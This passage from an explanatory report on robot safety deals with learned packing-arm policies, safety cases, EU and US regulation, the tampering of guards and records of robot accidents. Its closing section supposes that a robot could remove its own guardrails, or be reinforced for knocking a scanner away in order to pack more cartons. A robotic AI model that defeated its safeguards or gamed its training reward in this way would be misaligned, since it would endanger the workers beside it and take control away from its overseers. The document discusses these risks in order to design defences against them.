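For the packing arm, each method could support a claim of roughly this kind:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| 300 clean test runs | With this software, at this bench, fewer than 1% of runs end in a failure (95% confidence) |
| Verification of a small network | The network that sets speed from measured distance never commands more than 0.5 m/s |
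| A verified barrier certificate | If the arm follows these equations, it never enters the forbidden region from these starting positions |
| Conformal prediction | At least 95% of hands will be within 12 cm of their predicted position if conditions stay the same |

None of them supports the claim that a VLA will not hit a hand, so the policy still needs an enforced limit.

Modest test results become much more valuable once that limit is in place. As a rough illustration, suppose the policy has run for 300 hours without a dangerous command, so the upper bound on the rate of such commands is one per 100 hours. That would be far too high for an arm without limits. But if the arm has a speed cap that fails once in a million hours, and staff test the cap every day, a fault lasts 12 hours on average and the cap is out of action 0.0012% of the time. A dangerous command then coincides with a failed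 cap about once in eight million hours. This calculation applies only to dangers that the cap would prevent, and it assumes that a fault in the cap doesn't also make the policy more likely to give a dangerous command.

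## Approval under standards and law

A claim that a speed cap fails once in a million hours is useful only if someone can check it. Before people work beside the arm, someone other than its designer usually examines the evidence. Depending on the machine and the country, this assessor may be a colleague, the customer's safety engineer or an independent certification firm.

### The case an assessor needs

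The written case starts with a list of hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. For a learned policy, the list should also include unintended behavior. IBF Solutions notes that the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, covers unintended behavior that an AI develops by itself. For each hazard that a safety function addresses, the case gives the reliability the function needs and the measurement that shows it works.

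Part of the packing arm's case might look like the table below. PL d for reduced speed and PL c for the emergency stop are ISO's defaults, and the other levels are illustrative results of the risk graph.

| Hazard | Safety function | Required level | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper pins a hand against the carton wall | Reduced speed after someone breaks the light curtain | PL d | Force on the measuring device, at most 280 N in the first half second and 140 N afterward |
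| A quick reach meets the arm before it has slowed | The same function | PL d | Time from broken beam to reduced speed, with the heaviest item |
| The arm swings into the folder's head | Position limit for gripper and elbow | PL d | Distance the arm travels past the boundary at top speed |
| The arm starts while the mechanic clears a jam | Power off until someone outside presses reset | PL d | Movement while the policy keeps sending commands |
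| Someone notices a danger that no other function has caught | Emergency stop | PL c | Stopping time and distance |

For each function, the engineer adds up the dangerous failure rates of the parts. If the light curtain has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the device that slows the motors 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, within the range for PL d. The assessor also checks that the circuit tolerates and detects faults as that level requires.

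The case then has to show that the learned policy can't override any of these functions. The design documents should establish that the policy's computer can't change the safety settings and that the safety functions take their readings from rated sensors instead of from the policy. The integrator can test this by replacing the policy with a deliberately hostile program that commands top speed toward the midline, keeps sending commands during a stop, floods the safety controller with messages and tries to rewrite the speed limit. No test can cover every attack, so the design argument still matters. If the design argument is sound and the system passes the tests, the assessor doesn't have to judge how the real policy chooses its movements.

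A designer can easily rely on unrated software in a safety case without noticing. The packing arm uses ordinary software to read barcodes and reject blades. If protecting the folder's hands depends on rejecting blades, the barcode check counts as a safety function under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and needs evidence of its reliability. The designer could build a rated check or pack blades on a separate, fenced line. Training a policy to move gently raises the same problem if the safety case relies on it to prevent injuries.

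### Three uses of AI

The difficulty of making the case depends mainly on what the AI does. Technical report TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) published on AI and functional safety, covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that finds hands in a camera image and tells the packing arm to slow down;
- AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function keeps the equipment safe, such as the arm's learned policy behind a speed cap;
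- AI as a tool for developing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts the safety controller's program.

A network inside a safety function is the hardest to approve. The problems ISO/IEC list include the lack of a complete specification beforehand, tests that can cover only part of what the network may encounter, and performance that may drift as conditions change. Suppose a hand detector misses one hand in 1,000 and the folder reaches in 60 times an hour. The detector would then miss 0.06 hands an hour, 60,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. To meet that limit, it could miss only one hand in 60 million, far beyond what a factory could show by testing.

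When a conventional function keeps the equipment safe, the assessor does not have to resolve those questions about the policy. This route is easier for a learned policy because a speed cap can be specified in one line and engineers have long experience of how its parts fail. However, a conventional function responds only to what simple sensors can measure. The light curtain slows the arm for a carton flap as well as for a hand, and a factory that wants the arm to distinguish between them has to put AI back into the safety function.

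The development tool is usually easier to deal with than a learned detector, because the program it drafts stays the same once finished, and engineers can review and test it as they would a colleague's. They still have to review and test it fully, since a program that reads well can contain an error.

Safety filters can fall into either of the first two groups. TR 5469 has a section on supervision functions that use constraints to keep a system within safe limits. A filter that compares measured joint speeds with a cap is conventional. AEGIS and KNOWS use a learned model to identify the object to avoid, so they put AI inside a safety function if the safety case relies on them for protection. A designer can still use such a filter to reduce unnecessary stops without claiming that it provides protection.

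TR 5469 is a report that describes methods, so a product can't pass or fail it. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Part 3, the examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on April 11, 2026, according to its project record.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

On January 20, 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It covers the finished packing cell, and whoever builds it counts as the manufacturer, even a factory that builds one for its own use. The manufacturer must meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, compile technical documentation and declare that the machine conforms.

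Section 1.2.1 of Annex III makes something close to least privilege a legal requirement for machines that have fully or partially self-evolving behavior and operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe, and software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their decisions.

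Another part of the section requires the manufacturer of any machine to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A policy that could raise its own speed cap would break this rule.

The limit on movement space is easier to enforce than the limit on task, because a designer can use mechanical stops and safety-rated planes. No sensor measures whether an action belongs to a task. If someone leaves a box cutter on the conveyor and the arm starts slitting cartons with it, the arm may never leave its movement space. The requirement is also only as strict as the manufacturer's definition of the task and space. It would rule out very little for a household robot whose task is to carry out its owner's instructions. Where present technology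 can't meet one of Annex III's objectives, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that a third party must always certify. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in, if the systems ensure safety functions. For these machines, only the built-in system needs third-party certification.

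The third party is a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to assess products. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists type-examination, full quality assurance and unit verification among the procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines a design before the manufacturer produces it in quantity. Full quality assurance covers the manufacturer's system for design and production. Unit verification covers a single machine, which would suit a one-off packing cell.

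A packing arm whose policy plays no part in any safety function is in neither of the machine-learning categories, but some of its conventional parts may still need a notified body. Light curtains and safety controllers sold separately are on a second list, and a manufacturer can self-certify products on that list only if it follows harmonized standards. These are European standards that the Commission has officially listed, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

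At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials confirmed that a product on the second list gets no exemption if its standards are late. Copyright problems after a 2024 court judgment were delaying the listing of joint European and ISO standards, which now make up most of the general machinery standards. The European Commission (2026) was still preparing its first list of standards under the Regulation, and called it a priority.

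Assessors had even less guidance on AI. The standards bodies' representative at the 2025 meeting knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines used AI-based safety systems. The notified bodies had set up a working group. Ireland asked whether a machine would need two notified bodies, one for machinery and one for AI, and got no definite answer.

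### Is a frozen model self-evolving?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". It is unclear whether the term covers a network whose developers train it and then fix its parameters before sale, as most do.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that it does. It reads the Regulation as concerning a system's capacity for learned behavior, whether the learning happened before or after sale. Unlike a conventional safety system, a frozen network can still respond unexpectedly to patterns it has never encountered. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain business if regulators adopted this reading.

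Some of the Regulation's wording supports the opposite reading. Manufacturers must assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behavior, and a model with fixed parameters does not evolve. The distinction also has a technical basis. ISO/IEC warn that continued learning moves a function away from the behavior engineers tested, whereas a frozen model remains the one they tested.

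The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but the broad one better addresses the danger, because a frozen detector can miss a hand just as a learning one can. Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could build a frozen hand detector into its own arm and certify the arm without an outside assessor. The packing arm's policy has no safety function, so the dispute doesn't affect who assesses it, but it does affect whether the rule on task and movement space applies, since that rule also depends on the word "self-evolving".

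The Commission's official guide may narrow the disagreement, but it won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved the official guide's first four chapters on November 5, 2026, including one on protecting control systems from tampering. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

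Four associations of manufacturers of products such as construction equipment and machine tools asked for the two machine-learning categories to be postponed, according to IBF Solutions. The July 2026 amendments didn't postpone them. A manufacturer with a trained network in a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body, because wrongly assuming it doesn't need one could mean taking the product off the market.

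### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was due to add a second set of requirements. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products that need third-party assessment. The Act lists the laws covering these products in two sections. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to those under Section B, and the product's own law has to supply the rest.

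In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators reasoned that the two laws might overlap and that machinery's specific nature called for a simpler approach within its own law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, as a result, manufacturers in principle won't need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

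The Commission must write replacement rules into Annex III that apply by August 2, 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the AI Act provisions that these rules must reflect, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

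Trade unions objected, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry over the Act's safeguards. Manufacturers may use the Act's standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that are missing from the law.

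Ståhl and Romani also describe the period until August 2028 as a limbo. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even without the move to Section B. Their concern about content is better founded, since the replacement rules could turn out weaker or late. The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including the five-year log of safety software versions, will still apply from January 2027, but they contain nothing as specific as the AI Act's rules on training data.

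The interim standards offer little help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonized standard for high-risk AI. That standard covers a company's quality management and doesn't specify how often a hand detector may fail.

During the negotiations, the German machinery association VDMA supported moving machinery to Section B but said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a complicated halfway solution.

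The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The policy controlling a packing robot serves efficiency, but without limits it could break someone's wrist. If rated limits hold whatever the policy does, the manufacturer can argue that the policy's failure alone endangers nobody. Evidence that the policy can't override those limits would also support the case that it isn't a safety component.

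### Humanoids before their standards

Humanoids have the same legal deadline but no finished standard of their own. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a September review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and other legged robots. ISO had not published any of them. ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that actively control their balance, is the most likely to cover a humanoid walking around a factory, and it had no publication date. The new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was in its final approval stage.

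The lack of a standard doesn't ban a robot, but the manufacturer has to show directly that it meets Annex III, borrowing from existing standards where they fit. Which standards fit depends on the robot's task, so the same humanoid may need one set for a production line and another for service work. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define the robot's workplace, tasks and contact with people before talking to a supplier.

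Several parts of Annex III are hard for a walking robot to meet, because it falls when it loses power. The machine has to be stable, losing power must not create a hazardous situation, and a normal stop has to end with the actuators' power off. The Regulation also allows an operational stop with the power on, if the stopped condition is monitored and maintained. That suits a humanoid that has to keep balancing while it stands, but its balance controller has no established failure rate.

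The hazard requirements apply only where the hazard exists, so for now the manufacturer can base its case for approval on a fence or light curtain that keeps people away from the robot, as in the Siemens test cell. If the manufacturer instead relies on a learned balance controller to stop the robot safely beside people, that controller becomes part of a safety function. The robot may then need assessment by a notified body, depending on how regulators decide to treat frozen models.

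China is writing standards on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft from the industry ministry that was open for comment from August 25 to September 23. The draft sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover testing, capability grades, unique identifiers for robots, safety governance and ethics, among other subjects.

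The number of standards is a poor measure of how strictly they would limit a robot. A useful safety standard for humanoids would have to set requirements for falls, stopping and contact force, and Xinhua mentions none of these. In June, without waiting for the standards, two Chinese authorities started a program to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 units.

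### The US route

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation for industrial robots, and a manufacturer doesn't need federal approval before selling one. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory. The main one is ANSI/A3 R15.06, which many customers require in their purchase contracts. It is the national version of ISO 10218, so an integrator in the US would calculate largely the same separation distances and contact forces as one in the EU.

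Workplace law applies mainly to the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking out their power during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

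Manufacturers have more to fear from lawsuits. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their own employer for negligence, so they often sue the robot's manufacturer or the integrator. In many states, someone who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If a robot running a learned policy hits somebody at full speed, a rated speed cap is an obvious alternative, and the manufacturer would have to explain why the robot lacked one. Following R15.06 helps the defense but generally doesn't settle the case. Internal test results can also become evidence, which gives a company a reason to act on bad results.

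Liability law adapts quickly to new machines, because a court can judge the safety of a humanoid robot without waiting for ISO 25785-1. But it takes effect mostly after an injury, and a small company may not have the money to pay damages. The outcome also depends on expert witnesses, so a designer can't know beforehand exactly how much protection is enough.

Some manufacturers want to keep the US system voluntary. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has urged policymakers to favor voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding rules, Le Fil Robotique reports. She wants policymakers to build on work under way at the standards organizations ISO and ASTM and at NIST, the US government's measurement institute. This approach would give engineers more say over the details, but Agility would also benefit commercially from lighter rules.

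The EU and US systems differ less for the packing arm than this suggests. Because the arm's safety functions are conventional, its EU manufacturer can normally certify the finished cell without showing the case to an outside body. The manufacturer must still write the case before selling the cell, keep it, and produce it if the authorities ask. A US manufacturer could wait to write the case until a customer or a court demanded it, but by then it might be too late to make some of the measurements.

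## Keeping the limits in force after approval

Approval tests cover the machine as it was on the day of testing. Later, someone may raise the packing arm's speed cap to catch up on orders, fit a longer gripper without updating the tool length, or disable a gate switch to clear jams faster. The arm would still pack boxes as usual, so people might not notice the lost protection until the arm hit someone.

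### Who may change a limit

Operators need to start and stop the packing arm and choose among approved jobs. Programmers also need to edit the task program. Neither group needs to change the speed cap, so the safety settings should require a separate password, and only people who can arrange new safety tests should have one. Each of these people needs a different password, because a log can't show who made a change if everyone shares one. The computer that runs the learned policy should have no access to the safety settings.

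Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended requiring two keys, held by different people, for important permissions. One engineer could enter a new limit, and a second could release it after checking the test results. The log should record the old and new values, the reason for the change and the tests that followed. Nobody who can change a limit should be able to edit the log.

A checksum helps staff notice changes that nobody recorded. The controller calculates a short code from all its safety settings, and a random change to any of them has only about a one in four billion chance of leaving a 32-bit code the same. The integrator writes the code in the safety case, and whoever starts the shift compares it with the one on the controller's screen. A skilled intruder may be able to change the settings without changing a simple checksum, so a cryptographic signature is better against deliberate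 tampering. Neither method detects physical changes, such as moving the carton or fitting a different gripper.

Loosening a limit should also require someone to be at the machine, for example to turn a key on the controller cabinet. This stops a remote intruder from loosening it, and the person with the key can see who is near the machine. Tightening a limit is usually safe to do remotely, which helps if a company discovers that its robot arms brake too slowly and wants to slow a thousand of them at once.

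Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI in robots, write in an essay that a company may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down or reconfigure its robots, which limits how fast it can respond. Permanent network connections, they add, create security and privacy risks. A connection that can only tighten limits avoids much of this conflict. Loosening a limit would still require a visit to each robot. At 15 minutes per visit, a thousand arms would take 250 hours of work, which is acceptable for a change that should be rare. DJI, by contrast, used an app update to remove its enforced no-fly zones from drones already in use.

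Changes that loosen a limit can be easy to miss. For example, if someone enters too short a tool length, the fingertips can cross a boundary whose own setting hasn't changed. Tool length, payload and sensor zero points therefore need the same protection as the limits. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on verifying them.

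### What to test again after a change

A new gripper, product or task program changes the application that the integrator validated. The integrator doesn't have to repeat every test, only those whose results depended on whatever changed. For the packing arm, the list might look like this:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New gripper | Tool length, moving mass, grip force, shape of the contact area | Position limits, stopping time, grip force, contact force and pressure |
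| Heavier product | Effective mass, braking | Stopping time, contact force with the heaviest item |
| Sharper product | Contact pressure | Pressure, or keep people out of reach |
| New layout | Places where the arm could trap someone, distance to the light curtain | Contact force at each new place, position limits, curtain distance |
| New task program | Poses and places that the earlier tests covered | Contact force in any new ones |
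| New learned model | Evidence about the policy, and any safety function that uses the model | Attempts to override the limits, and every safety function that uses the model |
| New safety settings or controller software | The functions they affect | Those functions, then record the new checksum |
| Brake repair | Stopping time and distance | Both, at top speed with the heaviest item |

A small change in payload can push the arm over its force limit. If the heaviest item goes from 2 kg to 4 kg, the arm's effective mass rises from 15.5 kg to 17.5 kg. At 250 mm/s, this raises the predicted peak force on a pinned hand from 270 N to 286 N, which is over the 280 N limit. Lowering the speed cap to 240 mm/s would reduce the force to about 275 N.

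A new learned model needs little retesting if the safety case never relied on the old one, because contact forces measured at the enforced limits remain valid. But if the safety case relies on a filter that uses the model to detect hands, every update requires new evidence that the filter detects them.

Brakes wear and brackets work loose without anyone deciding to change them. Regularly measuring the stopping distance, and the contact force at one or two places, can catch this drift.

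### How often people defeat guards

In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a study of how often people deliberately defeat protective devices in metalworking companies. The study was based on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from labor inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. Specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third.

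Those figures are opinions, but inspectors also examined 202 cases of tampering during visits to companies. Most of the machines were fairly modern, and about half carried the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. Defeating the device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases required no special tool or key. In ten cases, the machine's manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code, a key or a connector. Inspectors could spot a bridged switch more easily than a changed setting, so HVBG warns that the sample may underrepresent software tampering.

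HVBG's successor, DGUV, surveyed all industries from 2020 to 2022. In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This figure is lower than the first survey's, and 57% of respondents thought the problem had become less common over the previous decade, but the first survey counted devices and the second counted machines. In the wood and metal industries, where the problem was first measured, the later figure was 39.6%, which shows no clear fall. The insurers also recruited respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media, which may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

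How often people defeat a guard depends heavily on its type. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as gates with a switch, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for devices such as light curtains. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. That favors the packing arm's light curtain over a gate that the folder would have to open for every carton.

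### Why people do it, and what that means for tight limits

When HVBG asked the machine operators what they gained by defeating the device, about a quarter named faster work or higher output. The next most common benefit was a better view of the process. More than 9% said the work was impossible otherwise, and others mentioned clearing faults or setting up the machine more quickly. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearing among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, and just over half named setup and repair.

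These tasks often require someone to watch the machine move at close range. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do that, the operator must either defeat the guard or leave the task undone. HVBG found no safe alternative for 30% to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated a guard for automatic running or setup.

Suppose the packing arm jams six times an hour. Clearing a jam takes 20 s, but opening the gate, walking around to the reset button and restarting add 90 s each time. The line loses 9 minutes an hour, or 15% of its output, to the restart procedure. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up would save that much time in 80 minutes. Training and warnings are unlikely to outweigh that incentive for long. Moving the reset button closer to the gate, but still outside it, would help, and fixing the cause of the jams would help more.

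A limit that is tighter than necessary creates the same incentive. The arm passes the force test at 250 mm/s, but if a cautious designer caps it at 100 mm/s when someone reaches in, a full cycle at the lower speed takes 17.5 s instead of 7.9 s. Staff who get tired of waiting may remove the cap, leaving the person at the bench worse off than with the looser limit. The contact thresholds must still be met, so if the arm is too slow at the highest safe speed, the designer has to change the layout, the padding or the gripper.

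For jams, cleaning and setup, a maintenance mode could let the mechanic move the arm slowly while holding down a switch, and end when the mechanic releases it. Temporary bypasses tend to last. HVBG found that people who had defeated a device for a particular task left it defeated during automatic running in 69% of cases. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a safety function for ordinary stops, such as at the end of a shift, partly so that people don't use the emergency stop for them. DGUV offers a method for assessing the incentive to defeat a guard, which a company can use during design, before delivery or in service.

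Operators may not feel they are taking a risk. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger from the tampering at 2.53 on average, while the inspectors rated it at 4.23. According to HVBG, this is because people who work at such a machine every day without an accident come to think of it as harmless.

Managers' tolerance of tampering also matters. In companies where managers tolerated it, respondents to the later survey estimated that 33% of machines had been tampered with, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported a resulting accident, compared with 17.9%. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because machines that are awkward to use could lead to both tolerance and accidents.

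### When robots injure people

Accident records also point to maintenance. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths by searching official accounts for words such as "robot". Twenty-four of the accounts mention maintenance. In 12 of the 17 that describe the type of maintenance, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In an accident that US investigators examined separately, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

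For some of the remaining 17 deaths, the account is too short to tell whether the death happened during normal operation. Maintenance appears in 42% of cases from the first half of the period and 73% from the second, when accounts were more detailed. Layne doesn't separately count deaths during teaching, when a person guides or programs the robot from close by. Older OSHA guidance lists programming, maintenance, testing, setup and adjustment among the situations in which many robot accidents occur.

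Layne recommends shutting the power off completely and locking the switch before such work. On the packing arm, the mechanic would put a personal padlock on the power switch and keep the key. The records don't show how many of the people who died were working with a defeated guard, but people often defeat guards to do the same tasks, so a designer should pay particular attention to jam clearing.

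The number of accidents found depends heavily on which records are searched. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports that a search of OSHA records found 37 robot accidents from 1984 to 2013, 27 of them fatal. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that US employers must file after severe injuries. Fixed robots caused 54 of these, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for sensors that can detect individual limbs, which a scanner set to find a whole person may miss.

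Milder injuries are much more common. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved at most seven days off work. In 445 of the 1,076 claims (about 41%), an object or machine struck, caught or crushed the worker. Many of the other workers strained themselves lifting parts, bumped into something or fell, and a speed cap on the robot would have prevented few of those injuries.

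The robot had power in 522 claims and no power in 202, and the other 352 didn't give enough detail to tell. These counts don't separate maintenance from normal running, because a robot may have power during both. In one case, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over the employee's hand. Suresh and colleagues also classed 76% of claims as collaborative, but their definition included work such as welding and material handling, so this doesn't mean that most claims involved arms designed for contact with people.

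Claims fell by 51% over the period. Better standards may have contributed, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate an injury rate because they lacked reliable numbers of workers. None of these counts gives injuries per hour of robot operation either, so they can't show whether one type of robot is safer than another. They also mostly predate robots with large learned policies.

### Changing limits over a network

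If a robot's safety settings can be changed remotely, an intruder can change them without entering the factory. In 2017, researchers at the security firm IOActive reported that they could do this to collaborative arms already on the market. A performance level (PL) doesn't protect against such changes, because a PL d function would enforce an intruder's 2 m/s speed cap as reliably as the original 250 mm/s.

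The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. WSPS's *Safety Connection*, a presentation on the new edition, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among its main topics. Part 2 covers cybersecurity in the design of the cell and in its section on the instruction handbook, which also covers remote interventions. It also provides for a single point of control, so that while someone controls the robot from one place, nobody can start it from another. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonized standards under the outgoing Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026, which gives manufacturers another reason to follow them.

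For the packing arm, a threat assessment could start by listing everything that can send data to the safety controller, such as the programmer's laptop, the manufacturer's service link and the policy's computer. Most of these don't need to change the settings, so the designer can remove their write access. Staff can also keep the service link unplugged except during scheduled repairs.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not cover household robots. Yet a household is less likely than a factory to have someone who verifies checksums or reads logs.

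### Robots that can reach their own safeguards

Unlike a web server, a robot with an arm may be able to reach its own safeguards, as Finnicum and King warned in 2011. Alt and colleagues argue that an advanced robot with access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, or get a higher score in training by altering the equipment instead of doing the task. They present this as a risk from future systems, not as something they have observed.

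A robot could defeat its own limits without wanting freedom. Suppose developers train the packing arm by trial and error and reward it for each carton packed. If the arm happens to bump the scanner bracket and turn the scanner away from the bench, it slows down less often and packs more cartons. Training could then reinforce the bump like any other useful movement. An arm could also knock the bracket by accident, or follow a person's instruction to hold a gate switch closed.

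The German cases show that people can quickly defeat many guards with their hands and ordinary objects. They suggest that a robot might need little dexterity to do the same, though they aren't evidence that it would. The European standard on gate switches that HVBG cites required designers to make the switches hard to defeat by hand or with available objects such as screws, keys and coins. A designer can apply the same test to the robot, counting everything it could pick up as an available object.

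The packing arm's force limit protects some safeguards better than others. If a bolt takes 50 N·m to loosen, an arm limited to 60 N would need a wrench at least 83 cm long. The force limit can't protect a button, which has to be out of reach or behind a locked cover. The reach limit also has to allow for held objects, since an arm can use a 50 cm cardboard tube to press a button beyond its fingertips. Sensors should be wired so that a lost signal stops the arm, although this doesn't help if a sensor still works but points the wrong way.

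A humanoid is harder to contain because it can walk to its own controller cabinet or another robot's. It also weakens the rule that a person must be at the machine to loosen a limit. A turned key used to be good evidence that a person was there, but a humanoid may be able to turn one too. An authorized person should keep the key, and the controller should require that person's own code as well.
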